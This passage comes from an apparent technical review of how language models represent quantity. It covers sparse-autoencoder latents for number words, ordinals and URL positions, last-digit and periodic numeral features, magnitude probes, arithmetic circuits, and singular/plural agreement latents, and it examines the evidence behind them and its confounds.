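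Frequency alone does not seem to put words in order. Cacioli matched 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar probability and compared the distances between their vectors. Only the numbers lay along an ordered scale. Distances between nouns correlated at 0.41 to 0.66 with differences in meaning, but only at 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency rank. This is evidence against the frequency explanation, but it is not decisive for cluster 1370, because Cacioli studied numerals in other models, mainly in the upper half of their layers.

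Testing words whose frequency does not fall as their value rises could separate the two explanations. "Ten" is a good candidate because round numbers are unusually common. If the latents follow value, "ten" should lie beyond "nine", but if they follow rarity, it may lie among the smaller numbers. Changing the capitalization could also help, because "Seven", "seven" and "SEVEN" have the same value but very different frequencies. Latents for value should keep the numbers in the same order however they are capitalized. Words in other languages, such as the French "sept", would test the same thing with less similar tokens.

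Clarke and colleagues give the cluster's range as "two" to "ten". A code for size should continue to "eleven" and "twelve", whereas associations with particular words could stop anywhere. If "eleven" doesn't activate the cluster, the two latents at best encode a short list of words and preserve their order.

As with the cluster on "of", nobody has intervened on these latents. One of Cacioli's experiments indicates what to expect if someone did. He trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number, then shifted Llama-3-8B's activations along the probe's direction while the model compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, the shift changed the probability of the model's answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the numbers were most clearly in order, the effect was only 1.2 times that of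 random directions.

A latent near the input could matter for comparisons, and a neat order is weak evidence that the model uses it. But the probe had 4,096 dimensions to fit 26 numbers, so it could fit them perfectly, and Cacioli notes that the direction is not unique. A comparable experiment on cluster 1370 would set latents 8129 and 6449 to their values for "eight" while the model reads "three", then check whether the model treats the quantity as larger.

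### The missing "one"

Clarke and colleagues used a linear probe to investigate the absence of "one" from cluster 1370. They trained the probe to recognise the words from "one" to "ten" and to reject digits, then measured how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's. The cluster's latents were among the ten closest, but the closest was latent 9869, which is most active on "one" and lies outside the cluster. This latent rarely shares a token with the other number-word latents, so the clustering method correctly excluded it.

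The probe only detects whether a word is on a list, so a latent that points in the probe's direction has something in common with number words, but not necessarily size. A useful control would be to train a probe on ten unrelated words, which it might detect just as well. The original probe's direction may also be biased towards "one", because "one" would have supplied many of the positive examples if the training texts contained the words at their ordinary frequencies.

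Clarke and colleagues suggest that feature absorption may explain the odd grouping. If so, the latents for "two", "three" and so on share the properties common to number words, while the latent for "one" carries those properties by itself. A more general latent could then stay inactive on "one", as the "starts with S" latent did on "short". They add that earlier work found absorption more common in JumpReLU autoencoders, the type used here.

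The comparison with "short" is imperfect because the "short" latent was only weakly aligned with its probe, whereas latent 9869 is more aligned than any other. A simpler explanation is that an autoencoder might give "one" a separate latent just because the word often isn't a number, as in "no one", "this one" or "one should know".

A cluster for the months in GPT-2 Small has a similar gap. It has no latent for "May", although the autoencoder contains an isolated latent that appears to correspond to that month. "May" is also a verb and a name, so the missing word in both clusters has other common uses. The autoencoder for GPT-2 Small used plain ReLU, so the gap can't be peculiar to JumpReLU. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and absorption also occurs in ReLU autoencoders.

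Chanin and colleagues' procedure could settle the question. They look for tokens that a probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents for the property are inactive. They then estimate each remaining latent's effect on the gap between the model's score for the right letter and its average score for the wrong ones. They count a case as absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples by hand, and the procedure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents absorb the property together.

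To apply this test to number words, we would need a task that depends on the property, such as asking the model whether a word names a number. Setting latent 9869 to zero on "one" should then make the model's answers worse. If absorption is the cause, most of that effect should disappear when we first remove the probe's direction from the latent. We would also need to find a general number-word latent that is active on the other number words but inactive on "one", because absorption requires such a latent.

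A Matryoshka autoencoder could provide an independent test for absorption. It trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations separately, which encourages general latents to stay general. Shi and colleagues report that this lowered absorption on the first-letter task in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity. If "one" activated the same general latents as "two" and "three" in such an autoencoder, absorption in the original autoencoder would look much more likely.

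### From "first" to "tenth"

Cluster 511, in layer 21 near the end of Gemma-2-2b, is active on ordinals. In a plot of its activations, the ordinals form separate groups in the right order up to "fourth" or "fifth" and overlap after that. Clarke and colleagues also ran the analysis on prompts with equal numbers of each ordinal from "zeroth" to "tenth", so that common ordinals could not dominate the plot.

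Across the full set of ordinals, latent 7341 is most active on "first", while latents 2795 and 6539 are about equally active on all of them. The examples that activate each of these three latents most would, on their own, suggest that all three are latents for "first". Latent 901 is more active on the higher ordinals. Clarke and colleagues interpret this as a change from a local code for the low ordinals to one based on how strongly latent 901 activates, possibly relative to latent 523.

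The cluster passes the order test only for the low ordinals, for reasons that aren't obvious. One possibility is that higher ordinals are rarer, so an autoencoder gains less by distinguishing them. Another is word form, because "first", "second" and "third" are irregular while the later ordinals all end in "-th". The crowding could also come from a genuine representation of quantity. Cacioli found that distances between numbers in three families of models follow the differences between their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 2 is more than six times as large as the step from 9 to 10.

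Compound ordinals would help show whether the latents follow the word or the place in the sequence. By layer 21, the vector at "first" in "the twenty-first runner" could easily include information from "twenty". If latent 7341 is as active there as on a plain "first", it follows the word. If latent 901 is active instead, the cluster follows the place in the sequence. Testing "1st" and "2nd" would show whether the latents respond to ordinals written with digits, and testing "wait a second" would show whether they respond to the word when it has nothing to do with order.

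An intervention this late in the network would be harder to interpret. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption in Gemma-2-2B beyond layer 17, because by then the model had copied the first-letter information from the word to the position where it answers. Changing the latents at "third" in layer 21 might likewise have no effect on the answer to a question about the order of runners, even if the model had used the ordinal earlier.

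### Characters after the slash

Cluster 125 contains five of the 24,576 latents in an autoencoder at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. They are active mainly in social media links, on the string of seemingly random characters after the slash, as in "twitter.com/e2zNEIdX". Most tokens in these strings are one or two characters long. Clarke and colleagues measured how far each single-character token was from the start of the string. Four of the latents are active on different sections of the string, and the fifth, latent 19054, responds mainly to lower-case letters.

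Unlike the other two clusters, the web address cluster involves no number words, so their frequency is irrelevant. The characters are close to random, so the current character reveals little about its position. The latents seem to track a running count that the model must compute from context. Clarke and colleagues call the code potentially compositional, but it could equally be a tiling, since each latent covers its own section.

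It is less clear whether the model counts characters or tokens since the slash. The two counts are correlated but not identical, because some tokens contain two characters. Researchers could distinguish them by comparing strings that reach the same character position after different numbers of tokens. The strings are also about ten characters long, so a token's distance from the start nearly determines its distance from the end. A latent that is active late in the string might represent "this link is about to end", which would be useful for predicting the next token. Researchers could use strings of unusual length to test whether the latent tracks distance from the start or from the end.

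Clarke and colleagues did not establish how precisely the latents encode position. Their plots show four latents over 11 positions, numbered 0 to 10. If each latent is active over one unbroken stretch, the stretches have at most eight endpoints, which divide the string into at most nine parts. Knowing which latents are active would then not be enough to identify all 11 positions, and the remaining information would have to come from how strongly they are active. Clarke and colleagues propose training one classifier to predict position from the latents and another to predict it from the model's own activations, then comparing their accuracy. If the classifier using the latents did much worse, the model would contain a finer count than this cluster of latents captures.

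The cluster can be tested by intervention, because a character count should affect where the model predicts a link will end. Replacing the activations from the third character with those from the ninth should make GPT-2 Small more likely to predict a space or line break next. To meet the use test, the size of this effect should depend on how far the intervention moves the count, and the same intervention should have little effect outside web addresses.

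Clarke and colleagues ask why position in a web address has a potentially compositional code while number words seem to rely on strength alone. The comparison is confounded because the clusters come from different models and depths, and from autoencoders with different widths and activation functions. Clarke and colleagues also note that a wider autoencoder might give every position in the address its own latent, in which case the composition would be a property of the autoencoder and not of GPT-2.

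## Numerals: last digits, periodic patterns and size

The latents in Gemma-2-2b that respond to the words "two" to "ten" are inactive on "2", so the model must represent numerals in some other way. Numerals are also harder to represent than number words, because ten digits can express any value. One solution is to represent a numeral in parts. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found autoencoder latents that respond to a numeral's last digit regardless of its other digits, so that "3", "13" and "83" activate the same latent.

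### Latents for the last digit

Gould and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between token positions. One head in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, turns an item in a sequence into the next one, promoting "Tuesday" after "Monday" and "6" after "5". To find out what information this head uses, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents on the output of the model's first feedforward (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately. The training tokens were the numerals from 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, and a much smaller set of number words, ordinals, months, days and letters.

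Gould and colleagues then removed each latent in turn from a numeral's reconstruction and measured how far the head's probability for the next number fell. They treated the latent that caused the largest fall as the numeral's most important one. Numerals below 100 with the same last digit tended to have the same most important latent. On average, 58.5% of the ten numerals with a given last digit shared one. They averaged these latents' directions over 100 training runs to get ten "mod 10" features, f₀ to f₉, named after the remainder when a number is divided by 10.

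A share of 58.5% leaves many exceptions. The autoencoder also had 512 latents for only about a thousand numeral tokens, or roughly one latent for every two tokens, which is very different from training on ordinary text. But the same pattern appeared with two other methods. A linear probe for the last digit learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the mod 10 features, and several individual neurons in the layer had peaks at every tenth numeral.

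The probe was trained only on numerals, but in the format test it also gave the correct position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 other tokens, including number words, ordinals, months, days and Roman numerals. "February", "second" and "twelve" all count as 2. The 102 tokens include variants in spacing and capitalization, so they are not independent cases. The errors included "January", "December" and three of the seven days. The feature f₁ matched "November", the eleventh month, better than "January".

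### Changing the last digit of 35

Any whole number can be written as n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit and m is the number of tens. For 35, r is 5 and m is 3. A mod 10 latent supplies the 5, but the model must get the 3 from something else in the vector. If the two parts are separate, replacing the first should produce a different number with the same tens:

x′ = x − k f₅ + k f₇

Here x is the vector for "35", and k is the strength of f₅ in it. The new vector should act like the one for "37", so the successor head should favour "38". When Gould and colleagues applied the same replacement to "fifth", the head favoured "eighth", the successor of "seventh". They tried such replacements on many tokens. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the replacements worked in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

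Replacing a digit with a smaller one usually failed. When the researchers replaced the 5 in "35" with a 3, they reported high scores for "43" instead of "33". (The head adds one, so the expected pair would be "44" and "34", but the example seems to omit that step.) They attribute the failure to the head's bias towards numbers larger than its input. The edited vector apparently still contained information about the original number's size, and the next number after 35 that ends in 3 is 43. The mod 10 features don't have this bias, so the head must also use other numerical information.

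Steering failed for days and letters. Even where it worked, the researchers tested only one path through the model. They multiplied the edited vectors by the head's weights and the output matrix without running the other layers. They showed separately that this path matters. In 64 numbered lists from ordinary text, this head contributed more than any other to the score of the correct next item.

The mod 10 latents therefore pass part of the intervention test, but they cannot pass the order test for size, because a larger number can have a smaller last digit, as 41 does compared with 39.

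### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

The last digit repeats every ten numbers, and later research found that it belongs to a wider periodic structure. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, designed a probe that assumes numbers lie on a set of waves. Given a model's vector x, the probe scores every candidate n from 0 to 999:

score(n) = Σⱼ aⱼ sin(ωⱼn + φⱼ) (Wx)ⱼ

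The probe multiplies x by the matrix W to get a list of values (100 in the standard setting) and pairs each value with one wave. It learns each wave's amplitude aⱼ, frequency ωⱼ and phase φⱼ, and predicts the candidate with the highest score. Because all numbers share the same waves, the probe can identify numbers that were not in its training data.

The researchers tested six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families on sentences about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. Accuracy on unseen numbers was above 90% in most cases, and the weakest results were mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but those trained on the artificial prompts did not generalize to ordinary sentences.

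A last-digit latent could come from a single wave of this kind. For example, cos(2π(n − 5)/10) equals 1 at 5, 15, 25 and 35, and about 0.81 at their immediate neighbours, so a latent that reads this wave with a threshold of 0.9 is active only on numerals that end in 5. The autoencoder might therefore be dividing one circle, on which 9 is next to 0, into the ten mod 10 latents. In that case the latents form a tiling with narrow tiles, and their apparent independence comes from the autoencoder.

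The waves are similar across model families. In the input embeddings of eight models, the 63 strongest frequencies were identical. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means less than it seems. But randomly chosen word pieces showed much less agreement at the same cutoff.

Periodicity can also arise without any useful representation of number. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly number embeddings vary at each period. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A periodic pattern in a model could therefore reflect these frequencies alone.

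They give a simple construction to show why a peak is not enough. Suppose that a single value represents each number:

e(n) = A r + B m

The strength of the period-10 peak depends only on A. If A is 1 and B is 0.001, every numeral below 1,000 that ends in 5 has a value between 5 and 5.1, and a linear classifier can easily recover the last digit. If A and B are both 1, the peak is just as strong, but the last digit cannot be recovered from the value because 8, 26, 35 and 44 all have the value 8.

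Real models can differ in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. A linear classifier could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with about 87% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 peak, but the classifier did no better than chance on its embeddings. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the training text with random ones of the same overall frequency, the transformer kept its peaks, but the classifier could no longer read the last digits. Transformers therefore learn last digits from how text uses numbers, which is good evidence that frequency is not the whole explanation.

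### Reading the size of a numeral

A last digit and an approximate size can together identify a number, so a model that represents last digits also needs some measure of magnitude. A probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B predicted magnitude almost perfectly on synthetic prompts (R² above 0.998). On scientific papers, the best probe reached an R² of only 0.51, and the median relative error rose from about 2.3% to 19%.

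The researchers say the synthetic result depends on probes overfitted to very specific prompts. They also suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, such as dates, measurements and labels, which the model may represent in different subspaces. This would fit what Hu and colleagues found when they compared numbers across tasks.

The probe's size estimates were also imprecise. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the estimates identified the larger number no better than guessing. A classifier trained directly on the comparison did better, particularly in four of the seven models, which suggests that these models compute the comparison separately.

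Yuchi and colleagues also looked for a causal link between the models' representations and their answers. While fine-tuning the models to answer comparison questions, they added a second objective that rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the larger number. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8%, although one of the seven models got slightly worse. Better representations may have led to better answers, but the experiment can't confirm this because the training changed both together.

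Such flexible probes cannot establish that models space numbers logarithmically. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) instead used principal component analysis, which finds the main direction of variation without using the numbers' values. They gave models a few equations such as "57=57" followed by an unfinished one, and took the vector at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around successive powers of ten. They fitted the gap between the average positions of neighbouring groups, i and i + 1, along the main direction to α βⁱ. β is 10 if the scale is linear, because each gap is ten times the previous one, and 1 if it is logarithmic, because the gaps are equal. A value below 1 means even stronger compression.

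Larger numbers also take up more tokens in many models, so the researchers repeated the analysis with random letter strings of matching lengths. The table gives β and the rank correlation between position and size, which is 1 when the order is perfect.

| Model | Numbers: order | Numbers: β | Letters: order | Letters: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
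| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Five of the six models keep the numbers in order and compress large values, as Cacioli's distance measurements would also predict. In Pythia-2.8B, however, letter strings are ordered and spaced almost like numbers, so length could explain the whole result. GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7B provide better evidence because their letter strings are poorly ordered. The results support compression more clearly than a logarithm, because the exact scale is uncertain. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a method that looks for a direction matching the numbers' values, β ranged from 1.15 to almost 15.

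### When spelling interferes with value

A numeral is both a number and a string of characters, and language models' similarity judgements reflect both. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. It compared the ratings with the numbers' logarithmic distance and with their edit distance, the fewest digit insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn one number into the other. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variance on average, edit distance alone about 21%, and both together about 73%. Labelling the inputs as integers reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it.

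This mixture of numerical and string distance also appears inside Llama-3.1-8B. The outputs of a linear probe trained to predict numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the correlation with edit distance is unavoidable, because numbers close in value often share their leading digits.

Similar spelling can lead a model to choose the wrong number. In one scenario, a model needed a compound at 785 parts per million and had to choose the test tube with the closer concentration, 685 or 791. Across many such problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube whose number was spelled more like the target 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47% and 0.41%. A last-digit latent would respond identically to 785 and 685, so a model that relied on it too heavily would make this mistake. However,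 the experiment did not trace the errors to particular latents.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is suited to the use test because a model has to use the numbers to produce an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the outputs of the feedforward layers from that layer onward. Because these latents approximate the model's computation, researchers can trace how one latent affects another.

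The latents compute the sum in two parallel parts. Some respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and activate latents for a sum that ends in 5. Others respond to approximate sizes, near 30 and near 59, and activate latents for a sum of roughly 92. Together, the two parts give 95. This resembles the split into r and m, except that the second part is an approximate size rather than an exact number of tens.

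Between the inputs and the sum are what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, such as a latent for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They explain why such a step is necessary. Before its threshold, a latent that reads the two numbers separately has the value

v(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c

where g and h are the contributions of the two numbers and c is a constant. It follows that

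v(1, 4) + v(2, 3) = v(1, 3) + v(2, 4)

If each number contributes separately to a latent's input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A latent for "the sum is 5" would need both of the first two inputs to exceed its threshold. At least one of the other two would then exceed it as well, so the latent would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. A model therefore cannot form a general latent for the sum of two separate numbers in one step.

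To test this account, the researchers set groups of latents to the negative of their normal activation. Suppressing the latents for the last digit 6 also suppressed those for the last digit of the sum, but left the approximate size mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The researchers warn against reading too much into such matches, and suppressing the last digit 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would suggest 92. Suppressing the approximate sizes of the inputs disrupted the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path.

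For numerals, this is the strongest evidence that a model uses such latents to calculate. The interventions separated two components of a number and mostly had the predicted effects on later latents. But they were crude, because they gave transcoder latents negative activations, which never occur in normal use. A more precise test would replace the latents for a last digit of 6 with those for 7 and check whether the answer becomes 96. Even the largest transcoder for this model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%, so it may have missed other parts of the calculation.

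Štefánik and colleagues changed the model's representation of the answer instead of the inputs. When a model was about to give a wrong result, they mixed its activation with a vector that their probe decoded as the correct number. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. Later layers can therefore turn the periodic pattern into an answer. But the researchers supplied the correct result and chose the best mixing strength for each setting, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had used the pattern to calculate.

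### The value of a numeral and the size of a set

None of these experiments required a model to count anything. The text "35 runners" states the value, whereas a model given a list of 35 names would have to count them. The last digit is also a property of the written numeral rather than the set, and it depends on the base. Thirty-five is written "35" in base 10, "43" in base 8 and "25" in base 15. Fu and colleagues found that the periodic structure depends on the base too. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read from models trained on addition in base 10, while those for 3, 5 and 15 could be read from models trained in base 15.

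Gould and colleagues' work offers a slight hint of a connection to collections. They trained a linear map to extract a token's position in a sequence, such as the 2 in "February", and informally tried it on words outside any sequence. It gave 3 for "triangle" and 7 for "week". But these numbers are facts associated with single words, and the input contained no sides or days to count. A better test would check whether the latent for a last digit of 3 activates at the end of lists of 13 and 23 items but not lists of 12 and 24. If it did, the model would probably have counted the items and represented the total in decimal form.

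## Singular and plural

The coarsest distinction of quantity is between one and more than one, and English marks it on most nouns. A language model must track this distinction to continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". A latent that activates on plural nouns might therefore encode a rough amount, or only the grammatical number that the verb must match.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, in which Solinsky and Pakhomov traced grammatical number from the subject to the verb in Pythia-70M, which has only six layers. Unlike the work on "some of" and "two" to "ten", their study includes causal interventions.

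### From noun to verb in Pythia-70M

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on the separate outputs of the attention and feedforward (MLP) layers. They avoided the residual stream because it mixes contributions from every earlier layer. They also trained autoencoders on the embedding matrix, which gives each token its first vector, and on the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. A label such as 0:mlp:134 gives the layer (counting from 0), the component and the latent's number. The prefix "we" stands for the embedding matrix and "wu" for the unembedding matrix.

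The test sentences came in pairs that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park". Many came from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), an earlier study of the same model. That study explained most of the model's agreement performance with fewer than 100 latents and error terms, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

To find candidates, the researchers compared each latent's activations on the two halves of the pairs using Cliff's delta:

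δ = P(plural > singular) − P(plural < singular)

Suppose a latent has activations of 4, 6 and 8 on three plural nouns and 0, 1 and 5 on three singular ones. The plural activation is higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons and lower in one, so δ is 7/9, or about 0.78. The researchers kept latents with a δ above 0.7 or below −0.7.

They also measured the model's preference for singular verbs, using 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token. They didn't compare only "is" with "are" because a latent could change the probabilities of those two words by promoting a tense such as "is running". For each verb they took ln(P(singular form) / P(plural form)), then added up the results, giving likelier verbs more weight. They lowered the score if an intervention changed how likely the verbs were overall.

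They then patched one latent at a time between the two sentences of a pair. If B_s and B_p are the preferences for singular verbs in the singular and plural sentences, and B_p→s is the preference in the plural sentence after the change, then

strength = (B_p→s − B_p) / (B_s − B_p)

A strength of 1 means that changing the latent had as much effect as changing the noun. The opposite intervention, raising a plural latent in the singular sentence, has a corresponding strength.

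Latent 0:mlp:134 has a high activation on plural nouns and a low one on singular nouns. Lowering its activation on a plural subject shifted the model strongly towards singular verbs, while raising it on a singular subject had a weaker effect in the other direction. Lowering it also affected 5:attn:966, a later latent that promotes plural verbs, moving that latent an average of 75% of the way to its value in singular sentences.

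### Plural as the marked form

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia-70M marks the plural and leaves the singular unmarked, which linguists call a privative system. Almost all the noun latents they found had high activations for plurals. They found latents with high activations for singulars only in their set of longer sentences. The model also produced plural verbs mainly by suppressing wu:3016, a latent that promotes singular verbs by default.

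They repeated part of the analysis on the embedding matrices of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows a leading plural latent in each model. Each cell gives the strength of lowering the latent, then the strength of raising it.

| Model | Latent | "The men in the park" | "The men that the dog sees" | "The man that the dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | we:97 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
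| Gemma-2-2b | we:533 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | we:440 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In the last column, the latent is active on "dogs" because "dogs" is the subject of the next verb. Plural latents predominated in all three models, except for one singular latent in Llama. The difference in strength did not hold in Llama, where raising the main latent had the larger effect.

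These findings are separate, and the difference in strength is weaker evidence for a privative system. If the verb preference depended linearly on a latent, raising and lowering the latent by the same amount would have equal and opposite effects. Unequal strengths therefore show that the later layers respond nonlinearly, for instance because a plural verb needs several plural signals at once. They don't show how the model represents the noun's number.

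The shortage of singular latents could also come partly from the autoencoder. Suppose the model adds a vector u to plural nouns and −u to singular ones, marking both equally. An autoencoder can include −u in its learned offset and use a single latent with direction 2u for plurals. Singular nouns then need no active latent to mark number. This helps because only a limited number of latents can be active on each token, and it helps more if plurals are rarer.

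Work without autoencoders independently supports a singular default, at least for verbs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed larger Pythia models through training and found that after 256 and 512 steps, they always preferred singular verbs, whatever the subject. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) found that in an older recurrent model, support for plural verbs came mainly from plural nouns, while singular verbs also got strong support from words that have no grammatical number. Neither result rules out that models mark nouns as singular.

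### What a latent can cause and what the model uses it for

An intervention can make a latent do something it doesn't normally do. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that raising latent 4:mlp:961 at the end of sentences like "The man that the dog sees" strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. This effect made it look as if the latent handled agreement between a subject and a distant verb.

In "The man that the dogs see", the next verb has to agree with "man", but the normal activations of 4:mlp:961 follow the number of "dogs". The model therefore doesn't use 4:mlp:961 to choose that verb, even though it could push the choice either way. After this, the researchers also required a candidate's normal activations to fall into two separate ranges that matched its supposed role.

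*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a related distinction by giving each latent an input score and an output score, both based on the tokens that the latent's direction promotes most. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on what the model writes. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Latent 4:mlp:961 complicates this distinction because its activations and effects both involve plurals, but of different nouns.

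Latent 4:attn:429 is a better example of a latent that the model uses. When the main subject is plural, as in "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", the latent is active throughout the clause after "birds". It promotes a plural verb, which is correct at the end of the clause but can cause errors before that. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the latent still promotes a plural verb to match "lawyers". Removing the latent there increased the model's preference for singular verbs, so its ordinary activations help explain an error that the model makes without intervention.

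This is strong evidence that the latent is involved in agreement and, if anything, evidence against it encoding an amount. The latent is active on words like "he" and "looking", which do not refer to several things. It could still contain information about the birds, but the only known use of that information is to choose a verb.

Solinsky and Pakhomov studied an attention head that carries grammatical number from the subject to the end of the sentence. They removed latents one at a time from the head's query vector, which helps determine where it attends. This more than halved the link between 0:mlp:134 and 5:attn:966 for 11.04% of the latents. Removing random directions did so in 11.62% of cases, so they abandoned those latents. The same comparison with random directions would make the results for plural nouns more convincing.

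### Plural latents across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. Some of the latents they found indicate plural nouns across languages, so these latents can't simply be detecting the English ending "-s".

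They trained a linear probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, then estimated which latents most affected its predictions. Among the 32 most influential latents for a concept, the overlap between languages reached 50%. The overlap was greater for concepts that occur in many languages, such as grammatical number. Removing all latents shared by at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' average performance to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. These averages cover several concepts, including gender and tense. Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers chose the latents for their effect on the probes.

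The translation experiments are a more independent test. Brinkmann and colleagues set a single latent to a multiple of its highest recorded activation while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation as intended, usually without affecting the other concepts. But for some concepts, changing one latent was often not enough, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some latents that had a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

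Being shared across languages helps a latent with the format test, but features for grammar can be shared across languages too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a single neuron that is active on plural nouns in several languages. One of its examples is the Russian *sinimi*, a plural form of the adjective "deep blue", which gets its plural ending from agreement with a noun. One of Solinsky and Pakhomov's latents for plural verbs also promotes forms in several languages, including Portuguese *são*, French *sont* and Italian *hanno*.

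Turkish could distinguish the two explanations, because its nouns normally stay singular after a numeral. "Three apples" is *üç elma*, literally "three apple". A latent for "more than one" should be active by the end of this phrase, while one for plural nouns should not.

### Scissors, zero apples and one deer

English also has many expressions like "scissors", in which the amount and the grammar come apart.

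| Expression | Amount | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| "these scissors" | one tool | plural |
| "zero apples" | none | plural |
| "one deer" | one animal | singular |
| "two deer" | two animals | plural |
| "the committee" | several people | singular in American English, often plural in British English |
| "the rice" | many grains | singular |
| "more than one student" | at least two people | singular |

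*Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization* (2022) recommends further research on several of these types, including nouns like "fish" that have the same form in the singular and plural. Collective nouns are useful because some verbs, such as "meet", require a group. *Plurals* (2014) points out that "Jimi met" is unacceptable, but "Jimi and Dusty met" is fine, as is a sentence in which a committee met. A latent for several people should therefore respond to "committee", even when the next verb is singular.

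Solinsky and Pakhomov ran none of these tests. They mention "one deer" only as an example of number that the model must get from context, and suggest sentences with "the two dogs" as an extension.

Latents in the embedding matrix and the first MLP layer of Pythia-70M, though, depend on a single token, because no attention layer has yet brought in information from other words. Latent 0:mlp:134 must therefore have the same activation on "apples" after "zero", "two" and "two million", and the same activation on "deer" after "one" and "two". It cannot pass the order test and can only encode something about the word. A representation of the actual amount would have to arise later in the network.

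The words that activate Pythia's embedding latents most strongly also don't fit a general concept of "more than one". One latent favours people, such as "women", "children" and "farmers", another favours objects such as lamps and trucks, and a third favours art, religion and communication. A latent for amount should respond to plurals on any of these topics. Spelling doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the words include irregular plurals like "men". But the third latent also responds strongly to "Davies", "Richards" and "Music", which are not plurals. Gemma and Llama each had one dominant plural latent instead, which may be more general.

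The verb measure has a similar weakness. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) notes that English also uses the "plural" verb form with "I" and singular "you". So a latent that promotes "know" over "knows" might represent only that the subject isn't third-person singular, not that it is plural.

Researchers could remove agreement from the test by using past-tense verbs, most of which have the same form for singular and plural subjects. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) used such verbs to teach models invented nouns whose plurality was apparent only from meaning. Researchers could check whether later plural latents activate on an invented noun after a sentence like "The wug gathered in the hall".

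The use test could be to give a model the sentence "She fed the dogs" and then ask whether she fed more than one animal. No verb agrees with "dogs", because it is the object. If lowering the plural latents on "dogs" changed the answer to "no", while random changes of the same size did not, the latents would affect more than verb agreement. Pythia-70M is probably too small to answer reliably, but Gemma-2-2b or Llama-3.1-8B might be able to.

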